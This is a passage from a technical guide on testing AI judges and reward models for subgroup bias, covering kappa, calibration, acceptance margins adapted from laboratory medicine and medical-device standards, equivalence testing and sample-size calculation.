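Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave their usual share of passes and fails at random. If both pass 90% of answers, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²).

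Kappa therefore depends on how common each verdict is. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives two examples in which raters agree on 85 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.70 when the verdicts are split about evenly, but 0.32 when one rater says yes to 85 items and the other to 90.

This makes kappa a poor way to compare subgroups. The next table uses the judge from the earlier example, with one extra row in which 93% of the English answers are good:

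| Subgroup | Share of good answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.60 |
| English | 93% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 89% | 0.41 |
| Swahili | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.40 |

The judge is equally accurate in the two English rows, but kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.41 while agreement rises. The last two rows have almost the same kappa, although the judge is clearly worse at catching bad answers in Swahili. *Surgeons agree more on treatment recommendations than on classification*, a study of shoulder fractures, warns against comparing agreement measures between populations in which the categories are not equally common.

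Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a different coefficient, the B-statistic, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts. It is 0.82 in their lopsided example, even though each rater rejects at most half of the items that the other rejects. The B-statistic can therefore be high even when specificity is low, and neither coefficient shows whether a judge is too generous or too harsh.

### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

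Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the judges agreed with the human choices 79% to 85% of the time, but the judges' kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper concludes that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48 and attributes the gap to chance agreement.

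The figures are right, but chance explains only a small part of the gap. MT-Bench allows three verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The paper also says that balanced verdicts increase chance agreement, but they reduce it.

Most of the gap probably comes from ties. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the original MT-Bench paper, reports that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. If one third agreement is expected by chance, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

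People don't agree with each other much better on this benchmark. They agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.44 by the same calculation. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478 between human raters on MT-Bench. A judge's kappa of 0.48 may therefore be about as high as a typical person's.

Agreement also depends on the kind of question. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. If these were two subgroups in one test, the judge would look far worse on the MT-Bench questions, but much of the difference could come from the human labels.

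### Giving a preference a direction

When a judge picks the better of two answers, it can be "too generous" only toward one kind of answer over another, such as longer answers over shorter ones. The analyst can measure this by taking how often the judge picks the longer answer and subtracting how often people do. Both answers share the properties of the prompt, such as its language, so for these the analyst can instead compare how often the judge agrees with people in each language or, if the scorer gives probabilities, whether it is too confident.

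Testers should present each pair in both orders, because some judges favour the answer in a particular position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992, yet picked the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. The effect also varies with the kind of input. For the median judge, swapping the order changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

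Reward models give more information than a bare choice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a strength of eʳ, where r is its reward. An answer's probability of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the reward gap r_A − r_B. Subtracting the rewards cancels each prompt's arbitrary offset, so the analyst can compare this probability with how often people choose A without first mapping rewards onto a human scale. Ties can count as half a vote for each answer, as in *OSCAR* (2026), which fits the same model to 1,689 human votes to rank six chatbots.

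### Calibration curves by subgroup

A calibration curve plots predicted probabilities against what people actually chose:

1. For each pair, calculate the probability that the answer with the higher reward wins. This is always at least 50%.
2. Sort the pairs into bands of similar probability.
3. In each band, find how often people preferred the higher-reward answer.
4. Repeat this for each subgroup and draw the curves on the same axes.

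The signed calibration error is the predicted probability minus the observed share. If it is positive, the reward model is overconfident. In this invented example, each band has the same number of pairs in each language:

| Predicted | Observed, English | Observed, Swahili | Signed error, English | Signed error, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 54% | −6 | +6 |
| 75% | 83% | 67% | −8 | +8 |
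| 90% | 96% | 84% | −6 | +6 |

The model is underconfident in English and overconfident in Swahili. A prediction of 75% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, but the gap should have been about 1.6 in English and 0.7 in Swahili.

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which ignores the sign:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |observedₘ − predictedₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of pairs in band m and n is the total. The ECE is 6.7 points in both languages, so it shows no difference between them. If the analyst pools the languages, every band is perfectly calibrated and the ECE is zero.

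ECE also tends to be higher in small subgroups because it averages absolute errors, so random errors in different bands can't cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated model, a band at 75% would show an average absolute error of about 8 points with 20 pairs, but about 1.5 points with 500. A rare language could therefore look badly calibrated only because it has less data. The average signed error doesn't have this problem, but it can hide errors that cancel across bands, so the analyst still needs the calibration curve.

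### How miscalibration affects training

Overconfidence doesn't change which of two answers has the higher reward, so it makes no difference to best-of-N sampling on one prompt. It can matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects how much the model changes. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) derives this effect for a reward model that scores each of a coding agent's attempts to fix software from 0 to 1, rather than comparing pairs.

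For each attempt, there is a direction in which training can move the agent's parameters to make that attempt more likely. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update is the average of r × direction, where r is the reward. The ideal update would use c, which is 1 if the attempt really worked and 0 if it didn't. The error in the update is therefore:

average of (r − c) × direction

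If attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, they get 0.3 too much weight on average. Shum and colleagues conclude that a calibrated reward model causes no systematic error, because r − c, the score minus the actual outcome, averages zero at every score.

This conclusion also requires that, among attempts with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction of the update. Suppose an agent uses two methods of fixing bugs equally often, and the reward model gives both a score of 0.7. One method works 80% of the time and the other 60%. The scores are calibrated overall, but training on them doesn't favor the better method.

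If the scores for all attempts at one task are off by the same amount, such as 0.1 too high on a Swahili task, the average update doesn't change, because training can't make all possible attempts at that task more likely at once.

Shum and colleagues also trained agents with two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. One agent improved steadily, while the other's training collapsed. The reward model used in the collapsed run had about three times the other's ECE, but it was also worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the damage came from miscalibration.

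Their results also show that calibration can depend on which agent's work is being scored. One reward model had an ECE of 0.080 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.121 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. Another, trained mostly on failed attempts, had ECEs of 0.349 and 0.541. ECE doesn't show whether the scores given to either agent were too high or too low.

### Calibration in many groups at once

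Multicalibration extends the requirement from the whole dataset to a list of groups, which may overlap. For every group S on the list and every score α, the average outcome must match the score to within a small tolerance ε:

|average of (c − r) among items in S with score α| ≤ ε

The reward model in the example would fail if the two bug-fixing methods were on the list, because its error is 10 points for each. To meet the requirement, a developer can find a group and score level where the error is too large, shift those scores, and repeat until no such errors remain.

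A score of 0.7 then means about a 70% chance of success in every listed group. This holds for new data only if they resemble the labelled sample and that sample had enough items in each group at each score level.

There is no guarantee for groups that aren't on the list, even if they are combinations of groups that are. Suppose a scorer gives 0.7 to equal numbers of four kinds of answer, with these success rates:

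| | Mathematics | Writing | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Swahili | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Both languages | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The scorer is calibrated for each language and each task, but it is 10 points off in all four combinations. Adding the combinations to the list would reveal these errors, though each would need its own human labels.

Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee that a scorer is useful. A reward model that gave the first answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred would be calibrated in any group where people chose the first answer half the time, but it couldn't rank anything.

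Nor does it equalise sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a scorer gives every answer either 0.8 or 0.2, is perfectly calibrated in both languages, and passes answers with a score of 0.8:

| Subgroup | Answers with a score of 0.8 | Truly good | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 90% | 74% | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The scorer passes 90% of the Swahili answers, although only 74% are good. The average Swahili score is exactly 0.74, so a developer with calibrated probabilities can estimate the share of good answers by averaging the scores. Collot and colleagues describe averaging as less common than counting verdicts. If the developer instead uses the cut-off to decide which answers reach users, 69% of the bad Swahili answers will get through, compared with 20% of the bad English ones.

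## Setting the acceptance threshold

In the example of standard and second-language English, the judge's differential bias was 0.70 points, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.15. To decide whether that is good enough, the developer needs an acceptance margin, the largest differential bias they will tolerate. They should set the margin before the main study, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that gives the answer they want. For example, this judge would pass with a margin of 1.2 and fail with a margin of 0.2.

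### Three bases for a margin

In November 2014, specialists in laboratory medicine met in Milan to revise an older ranking of ways to limit a test's error. In the resulting statement, Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015), in *Defining analytical performance specifications*, reduced the ranking to three bases. The middle column below extends them to AI scorers:

| Basis in laboratory medicine | Equivalent for an AI scorer | Main weakness |
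|---|---|---|
| Effect of errors on patients | Effect on pass rates, rankings or trained models | Hard to measure |
| Biological variation in the quantity measured | Disagreement between human raters | Noisy raters make the margin lenient |
| State of the art | What the best current scorers achieve | May have nothing to do with what users need |

Sandberg and colleagues prefer the first two. They also say that one test may need different limits for different uses. A blood glucose test used in intensive care may need a different limit from one that people with diabetes use at home. Likewise, an AI judge used to screen medical answers before they reach patients could need a tighter limit than the same judge used to filter training data.

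Laboratories often can't base the threshold on how a test's error affects patients' health. *Internal quality control* explains that this effect is difficult to establish, so biological variation is the more common choice. In a 2017 survey described in *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, 42% of quality-control schemes used biological variation and 38% used the state of the art.

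### Working back from a decision

In *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies*, Horvath, Bossuyt and colleagues describe two ways to use outcomes. A direct study randomises patients between a more accurate and a less accurate version of a test and compares their health. An indirect study estimates how many decisions a given error would change. In one example, the share of dialysis patients who met a treatment target differed by 16% depending on which hormone test the laboratory used.

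Researchers could study a reward model directly by adding a known bias to its scores, training one language model on the biased scores and another on the original scores, and asking people to rate both models' outputs. As in a medical trial, detecting small effects would require large samples, and the technology might be out of date by the time the study ended.

The indirect method needs only a pilot sample. Suppose a judge has a pass mark of 6, and its scores for second-language answers would have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2 if it had no bias. If the scores are roughly normal, a bias changes the pass rate as follows:

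| Bias on second-language answers | Pass rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50% | −10 points |
| 0 | 60% | |
| +0.25 | 65% | +5 points |
| +0.5 | 69% | +9 points |
| +1.0 | 77% | +17 points |

If equally good standard answers pass 60% of the time, and the developer will accept a gap in pass rates of at most 10 percentage points between the two groups, the margin is 0.5 points on the rubric. Someone still has to choose the 10-percentage-point limit, but it is easier to argue about how many answers a judge wrongly passes or fails than about half a point on a rubric.

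Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, provide real data for this kind of calculation. Six AI judges scored solutions to German law exam cases from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. Three people had independently graded each of 45 solutions, 30 written by people (half of them with AI help) and 15 written by AI. The last two columns show the judges' pass rates for solutions by 12 AI systems, before and after the researchers removed each judge's bias:

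| Judge | Bias, human-written | Bias, AI-written | Differential bias | Pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +3.4 | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | +3.7 | 59% | 53% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | +6.3 | 71% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | +8.0 | 88% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | +11.4 | 74% | 46% |

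For the five judges that were too generous to AI-written solutions, each point of bias raised the pass rate by one to two percentage points. To keep pass rates accurate to within 5 percentage points, a developer would need a margin of about 2 to 5 points, depending on the judge.

For a ranking, the margin depends on the smallest lead the developer would act on. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by Δ points relative to short ones. If 60% of one system's answers are long, compared with 20% of another's, the first system gets a false lead of (0.6 − 0.2)Δ. To keep that lead below 0.2 points, Δ must be below 0.5. If the judge favours something present in all of one system's answers and none of the other's, the margin falls to 0.2.

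A less accurate test isn't always harmful. Horvath and colleagues describe home blood-clotting tests that are less precise than laboratory ones. Patients who used them to manage their own treatment still had fewer dangerous clots, probably because they could test more often. The acceptance margin for an AI judge can also be wider if people review its verdicts before anyone acts on them.

### Human disagreement

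A common rule in laboratory medicine limits bias to a quarter of the combined biological variation:

maximum bias = 0.25 × √(within-person variance + between-person variance)

The reference range for a blood test usually leaves out 5% of healthy people. A bias of this size would raise that share to about 5.7%.

For an AI scorer, variation between people scoring the same answer could replace within-person variation, and variation in quality between answers could replace between-person variation. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2 points, the margin is 0.25 × √5, or 0.56 points.

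The analogy is flawed because biological variation is part of what a laboratory test measures, while disagreement between raters is an error in the reference. If a developer hired careless raters, the formula would allow the scorer a larger bias.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, met this problem in a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. The test works as follows:

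1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human ratings for each.
2. Replace one of the three ratings with the judge's.
3. Compare the agreement within the mixed panels with that within the all-human panels, using Krippendorff's alpha.
4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, replacing the rating increases disagreement by less than 10%.

Disagreement here means 1 minus alpha. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.6, the mixed panels can fall to 0.56, and if the human alpha is 0.2, they can fall to 0.12. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

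Using human disagreement as a margin also requires care because a judge applies the same bias to every answer it scores, even if it scores a million. When many people share the rating, one person's severity affects only part of the data. A judge's differential bias could therefore do much more harm than one rater's, even if it is no larger than the gap between two typical raters.

### What the best scorers achieve

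The state of the art is the easiest basis because it requires only comparable results from other scorers. In Nagl and colleagues' data, three of the six judges had a differential bias below 4 points on the 100-point scale, so a margin of 4 would be achievable. But if every available judge overrated AI-written work by 10 points, the same reasoning would support a margin of 10.

Margins based on need can instead be too strict. *Analytical Sigma metrics* warns that newer limits based on biological variation may be too strict for any test on the market to meet. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the technology then has to improve. For an AI scorer, it makes sense to check whether the best current scorers can meet the margin, and to keep using human raters for any subgroup where none does.

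### Two rules from medical devices

Blood-pressure monitors and glucose meters have to meet different kinds of limit. ISO 81060-2 (2018), the international standard for testing automated blood-pressure monitors, requires a mean difference from the reference of no more than 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of the differences of no more than 8 mmHg, measured across at least 85 people.

A second requirement limits the standard deviation of the average differences across people. The limit is 6.95 mmHg for a monitor with no bias and falls as bias increases, reaching 4.79 mmHg at a bias of 5 mmHg. At both limits, about 85% of people would have an average error within 10 mmHg if the errors are normally distributed.

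Manufacturers whose monitors pass the general test still need further studies for groups such as pregnant women, in whom some monitors are less accurate. The equivalent for a judge would be to treat a test in English as covering only English.

For glucose meters, the rule is a required share of readings within a band. ISO 15197 (2013), the standard for home meters, requires 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the reference when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% at higher levels. FDA guidance from 2020 sets tighter limits for hospital meters than for home ones:

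| Use | 95% of readings within | Nearly all readings within |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 15% | 20% (for 99% of readings) |
| Hospital, 75 mg/dL or above | 12% | 15% (for 98% of readings) |
| Hospital, below 75 mg/dL | 12 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL (for 98% of readings) |

A developer could borrow this form and require 85% of a judge's scores to be within two points of the panel's. In the example of standard and second-language English, assuming normal differences, the results would be:

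| Answers | Bias | SD | Within two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.10 | 1.2 | 90% |
| Second-language | +0.80 | 1.5 | 76% |
| All | | | 87% |

The judge passes overall but fails on second-language answers. Removing its bias on those answers would raise their figure only to 82%, because its scores for them are too scattered. A limit on differential bias alone would not detect this scatter.

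### Error grids

Errors of the same size can have very different consequences. If a glucose meter shows 100 mg/dL when the true value is 50, the patient may not treat a dangerous low. If it shows 320 when the true value is 250, the error is larger, but the patient needs insulin either way.

An error grid takes account of this. It plots the meter's reading against the reference and divides the plot into zones according to what the patient would do. The Clarke grid, published in 1987, has five:

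- **A:** The reading is close enough for correct treatment.
- **B:** The reading is further off, but the error is unlikely to cause harm.
- **C:** The reading prompts unnecessary treatment.
- **D:** The reading hides a dangerous high or low.
- **E:** The reading leads to the opposite of the right treatment.

ISO 15197 requires 99% of readings to fall in zones A and B of a later grid, whose designers based it on a survey of 100 clinicians.

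A grid for a judge could weight errors in a similar way. In this invented example, the judge decides which medical answers reach users:

| Judge's decision | Weight | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the panel's | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Rejects a good answer | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| Passes a mediocre answer | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Passes a dangerous answer | 20 | 0% | 2% |
| Total weight per 100 answers | | 12 | 52 |

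The judge agrees with people equally often in both languages, but its errors do over four times as much weighted harm in Swahili. The result depends heavily on the weight of 20, so the developer should ask people who understand the consequences to set the weights before the study.

### Thresholds already used for automated scoring

Educational testing has had a limit for subgroups since before AI judges existed. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, divide the difference between the machine's and the human mean by the typical standard deviation of the scores:

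standardised difference = (machine mean − human mean) / √((machine SD² + human SD²) / 2)

The result should be no more than 0.15 in absolute value overall and 0.10 in any subgroup of test-takers. The weighted kappa between machine and human should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.

If both sets of scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 2, the overall standardised difference is 0.24/2 = 0.12, which passes. For second-language answers it is 0.80/2 = 0.40, four times the subgroup limit. Standardising can also show that a small-looking bias matters. Gao and colleagues' AI grader scored only 1.26 points below the faculty on a 100-point scale, but the scores varied so little that the standardised difference is 0.31.

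The framework has two weaknesses here. It limits each subgroup's bias separately, so two subgroups with biases of +0.10 and −0.10 would both pass despite differing by 0.20. It also checks only the estimated bias against the limit, ignoring its confidence interval. With 50 answers and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the differences, an unbiased judge would exceed the subgroup limit about a third of the time.

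*Judge's Verdict* bases its threshold on how much human agreement varies. Han and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of their three human annotators, then the standard deviation of the three kappas. They call a judge human-like if its average kappa with the annotators is within one standard deviation of the human average. Judges above that range also reach the top tier.

One standard deviation was only about 0.02 in kappa, so this is a strict test. But it depends on three particular people, and a less evenly matched group would have made it easier. The chosen rule put 27 of the 54 judges in the top tier, while a cut-off of half a standard deviation would have put 18 there and a cut-off of 1.96 would have put 33. The rule also doesn't check subgroups.

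*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a judge with one human annotator at a time. For each annotator, the analyst calculates the rate at which the judge matches the other annotators at least as well as that person does, and the rate at which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. The judge wins the comparison if a statistical test shows that its rate is less than ε below the person's. It passes if it wins against at least half the annotators. The test includes the allowance ε because a judge is cheaper than a person.

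Nagl and colleagues used an ε of 0.15 and ran the test separately on human-written and AI-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini won against three of five reviewers on the human-written solutions and none on the AI-written ones. Its average bias was close to zero on both, so the test may have detected less consistent scoring that a comparison of means would miss. But there were only 15 AI-written solutions, and each reviewer graded far fewer than the 50 to 100 that the test's creators recommend.

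In a separate comparison with one expert's grades, Nagl and colleagues used an ε of 0.20 and called it stricter, but a larger ε makes the test easier to pass.

Omar and colleagues offer an optional version of their test that checks whether the judge can replace a rater within each group of raters, such as a demographic group. An analyst could also run the test separately for each kind of input, but it would show only how well the judge agrees with people, not whether it scores too high or too low.

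*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies and found that, where researchers had compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Labels such as "moderate" and "strong" don't work as acceptance thresholds, because correlation doesn't measure bias.

### Pass, fail or undecided

As in the FDA's draft for oximeters, a scorer passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. It fails if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise the study hasn't settled the question. With a margin of 0.5 in either direction:

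| 95% interval for the differential bias | Significantly different from zero? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.3 | No | Pass |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Yes | Pass |
| −0.3 to 0.9 | No | Undecided |
| 0.25 to 1.15 | Yes | Undecided |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | Yes | Fail |

The fourth row is the judge in the running example. The best estimate of 0.70 is above the margin, but the true value could be as low as 0.25. The developer should treat the judge as not having passed until there are more data.

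Statisticians call this approach equivalence testing. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Using a 95% interval is somewhat stricter.

If a scorer has to pass in every subgroup, the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subgroups, because a scorer with an unacceptable bias in one of them still has at most a 2.5% chance of passing there. But a good scorer is more likely to fail at least one test by chance when there are more subgroups, so testing many of them requires more data.

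Researchers often treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a July 2026 study, reports that its judge's bias towards GPT over Claude is 0.18 points on a 1-to-5 scale and "does not reach significance (p=0.07)".

That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.37. The data are compatible both with no differential bias and with a bias of more than a third of a point in GPT's favour, so the result would be undecided with a margin of 0.2.

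The study's main conclusions are safe for a different reason. It used strong and weak models from both families equally often, so a constant bonus for GPT outputs would cancel out when comparing strong models with weak ones, but would bias a comparison of GPT with Claude.

An estimate close to zero can be just as inconclusive. GPT-5.4-mini's differential bias between human-written and AI-written law solutions was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +10 if the solutions are treated as independent. Nagl and colleagues used the same judge to compare people working with AI help against the leading AI systems. Their equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in the judge's scores, but not in actual quality, because the judge could favour one side by more than 5 points.

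### Is any margin arbitrary?

A critic could say that a margin of 0.5 has no scientific basis and officially permits some unfairness. A judge with a true differential bias of 0.3 could pass, and some people would get worse treatment because of it. Medicine has a similar debate. Haeckel, Wosniok and Streichert (2015), in *Optimizing the use of the “state-of-the-art” performance criteria*, point out that outcome studies are hard to do and that the other outcome-based methods rest largely on experts' subjective opinions. They consider biological variation and the state of the art more objective. But if the limit is based on biological variation, someone still has to decide that a quarter of that variation is acceptable, rather than a tenth.

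The critic is right that no calculation can determine how much unfairness is acceptable. But a margin of zero wouldn't work, because every confidence interval has some width, so no scorer could pass.

A developer who doesn't state a margin still applies one, and it grows as the study gets less precise. Suppose the developer accepts any judge whose differential bias isn't statistically significant. With the 50 second-language answers in the running example, this rule would accept any measured gap up to 0.45 points. If those answers came from only ten prompts, it would accept gaps up to 0.76, and the judge with a gap of 0.70 would pass.

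This is a good argument for stating a margin, but it doesn't justify any particular number. Sandberg and colleagues recommend publishing the rationale, the source and the quality of the evidence with every limit. In the example, a developer could write that 0.5 points corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points in pass rates, according to a pilot study. Second-language writers could object that a 10-percentage-point gap is too large. When a judge passes, the developer should also publish the measured gap and its interval so people can see how much bias remains.

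## Calculating the sample size for each subgroup

With a margin of 0.5 points, the judge in the running example neither passed nor failed. The study had only 50 second-language answers, so even a judge with no differential bias would have had an 18% chance of passing. A developer can calculate how many answers are needed before hiring any raters, because the number depends on the aim of the study, the margin and how widely the differences scatter.

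The calculations below use the example's standard deviations, 1.2 points for standard English and 1.5 for second-language English. The first calculations assume that every answer responds to a different prompt.

### Estimating a limit of agreement

For n answers whose differences have a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for each limit of agreement extends this far on either side:

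half-width = 1.96 × s × √(3/n)

| Answers | Half-width if s is 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.36 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many answers. Bland says in *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement* that he usually recommends 100 subjects and that 200 is even better.

A half-width of h requires n = 3 × (1.96s/h)² answers, which is 104 for a half-width of 0.5. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives the same formula in terms of the interval's full width. Confusing the two widths makes the sample either four times or a quarter of the size needed.

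The value of s normally comes from a pilot and may be wrong. If 30 pilot answers give a standard deviation of 1.5, the true value could be as high as 2.0, in which case the study would need almost 80% more answers.

### Detecting a gap

With n answers in each of two subgroups, the standard error of the differential bias is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). The result is significant at the 5% level if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap varies around the true one, and 80% of studies will measure a gap no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap δ must therefore be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives:

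n per subgroup = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / δ²

The 80% is called the power of the study. In the running example, s₁² + s₂² is 3.69:

| True gap | Answers in each subgroup |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 725 |
| 0.3 | 322 |
| 0.5 | 116 |
| 0.7 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 29 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a formula of this form to compare two AI models. In its example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions.

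Miller also recommends giving both models the same questions, and a similar design works for subgroups. If every answer appears in two languages, the analyst can subtract the judge's error on one version from its error on the other. The variance in the formula then becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂, where r is the correlation between the two errors. If r is 0.5, detecting a gap of 0.5 requires 60 pairs of answers, instead of 116 separate answers in each language.

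### Showing that a gap is small enough

To pass, a judge needs a confidence interval that lies entirely inside the margin. The sample size depends on the distance between the true gap and the margin M:

n per subgroup = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / (M − |true gap|)²

If the true gap is zero, the interval could cross the margin on either side. To keep the total risk of missing a pass at 20%, the analyst allows 10% on each side, which changes 0.84 to 1.28 and |true gap| to zero. These are the results for a margin of 0.5:

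| True gap | Answers in each subgroup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 156 |
| 0.1 | 187 |
| 0.2 | 322 |
| 0.3 | 725 |
| 0.4 | 2,897 |

The row for 0.1 also allows for a small risk on the far side. A developer who plans for a true gap of zero will probably have too few answers, since few judges treat two subgroups exactly alike.

Adding answers to only one subgroup has a limited effect. If the developer keeps the 200 standard answers, the study needs 136 second-language answers when the true gap is zero and 527 when it is 0.2.

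### Estimating a specificity

For a judge that passes or fails answers, the margin of error on its specificity depends on the number of bad answers. For an expected specificity q₀ and a margin of error E:

bad answers needed = 1.96² × q₀(1 − q₀) / E²

If specificity is about 0.8 and the developer wants to know it to within 0.05, they need 246 answers that truly deserve to fail. Monti and colleagues divide this number by the proportion of such answers to get the total sample. If a quarter of the answers are bad, people need to label 984. In Jain and colleagues' programming data, where about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, people would need to label about 3,280 pieces of feedback.

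Comparing two subgroups can require fewer bad answers if the gap in specificity is large. To detect the difference between a specificity of 0.7 in English and 0.5 in Swahili with 80% power, a study needs about 91 bad answers in each language.

The developer can find more bad answers by sampling from weaker models, although those models' mistakes may be easier to spot. Having people label only the answers that the judge marked as failing wouldn't work, because the sample would leave out every bad answer that the judge passed.

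### Several answers to one prompt

Answers to the same prompt share causes of error, such as an ambiguous question or a mistake in the grading instructions, so each extra answer adds less information than the one before.

Suppose each of k prompts has m answers, and the differences for any two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The sum of one prompt's m differences has a variance of ms² + m(m − 1)ρs², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρs². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that prompt's average, and dividing by k gives the variance of the bias:

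variance of the bias = (s² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. With 150 prompts, 20 answers to each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 448 independent ones.

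| Answers to each of 150 prompts | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 300 | 231 |
| 5 | 750 | 341 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 448 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 500 |

The effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, however many answers the developer collects per prompt. Increasing the answers per prompt from 5 to 20 adds 2,250 answers but raises the effective sample size by only about 107.

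The analyst can estimate ρ from a pilot as σ²p / (σ²p + σ²w), where σ²p and σ²w are the variances between and within prompts from the earlier analysis of variance. In the ten-prompt version of the running example, ρ is 0.36, so the 50 second-language answers give about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Miller measured how much clustering matters on real tests of Anthropic models. The last column estimates the correlation that would produce each result if all groups were the same size:

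| Test | Questions | Groups of related questions | Increase in standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 0.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 0.1 |

These correlations are between the models' scores. The correlation between a judge's errors could be higher or lower, so it needs its own pilot.

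The effect can be even larger. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), language models simulated mental-health patients 28,800 times. Treating these outputs as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small, so the outputs provided only as much information as about 600 to 1,800 independent ones.

The usual methods can also fail when a subgroup has too few prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum for clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. For a small subgroup, it is probably safer to average the differences for each prompt and calculate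 a t interval from those averages.

If the same prompts appear in both subgroups, the design effect can overstate the sample size needed, because any error that a prompt causes equally in both subgroups cancels out of the difference between them.

### Prompts, answers or raters

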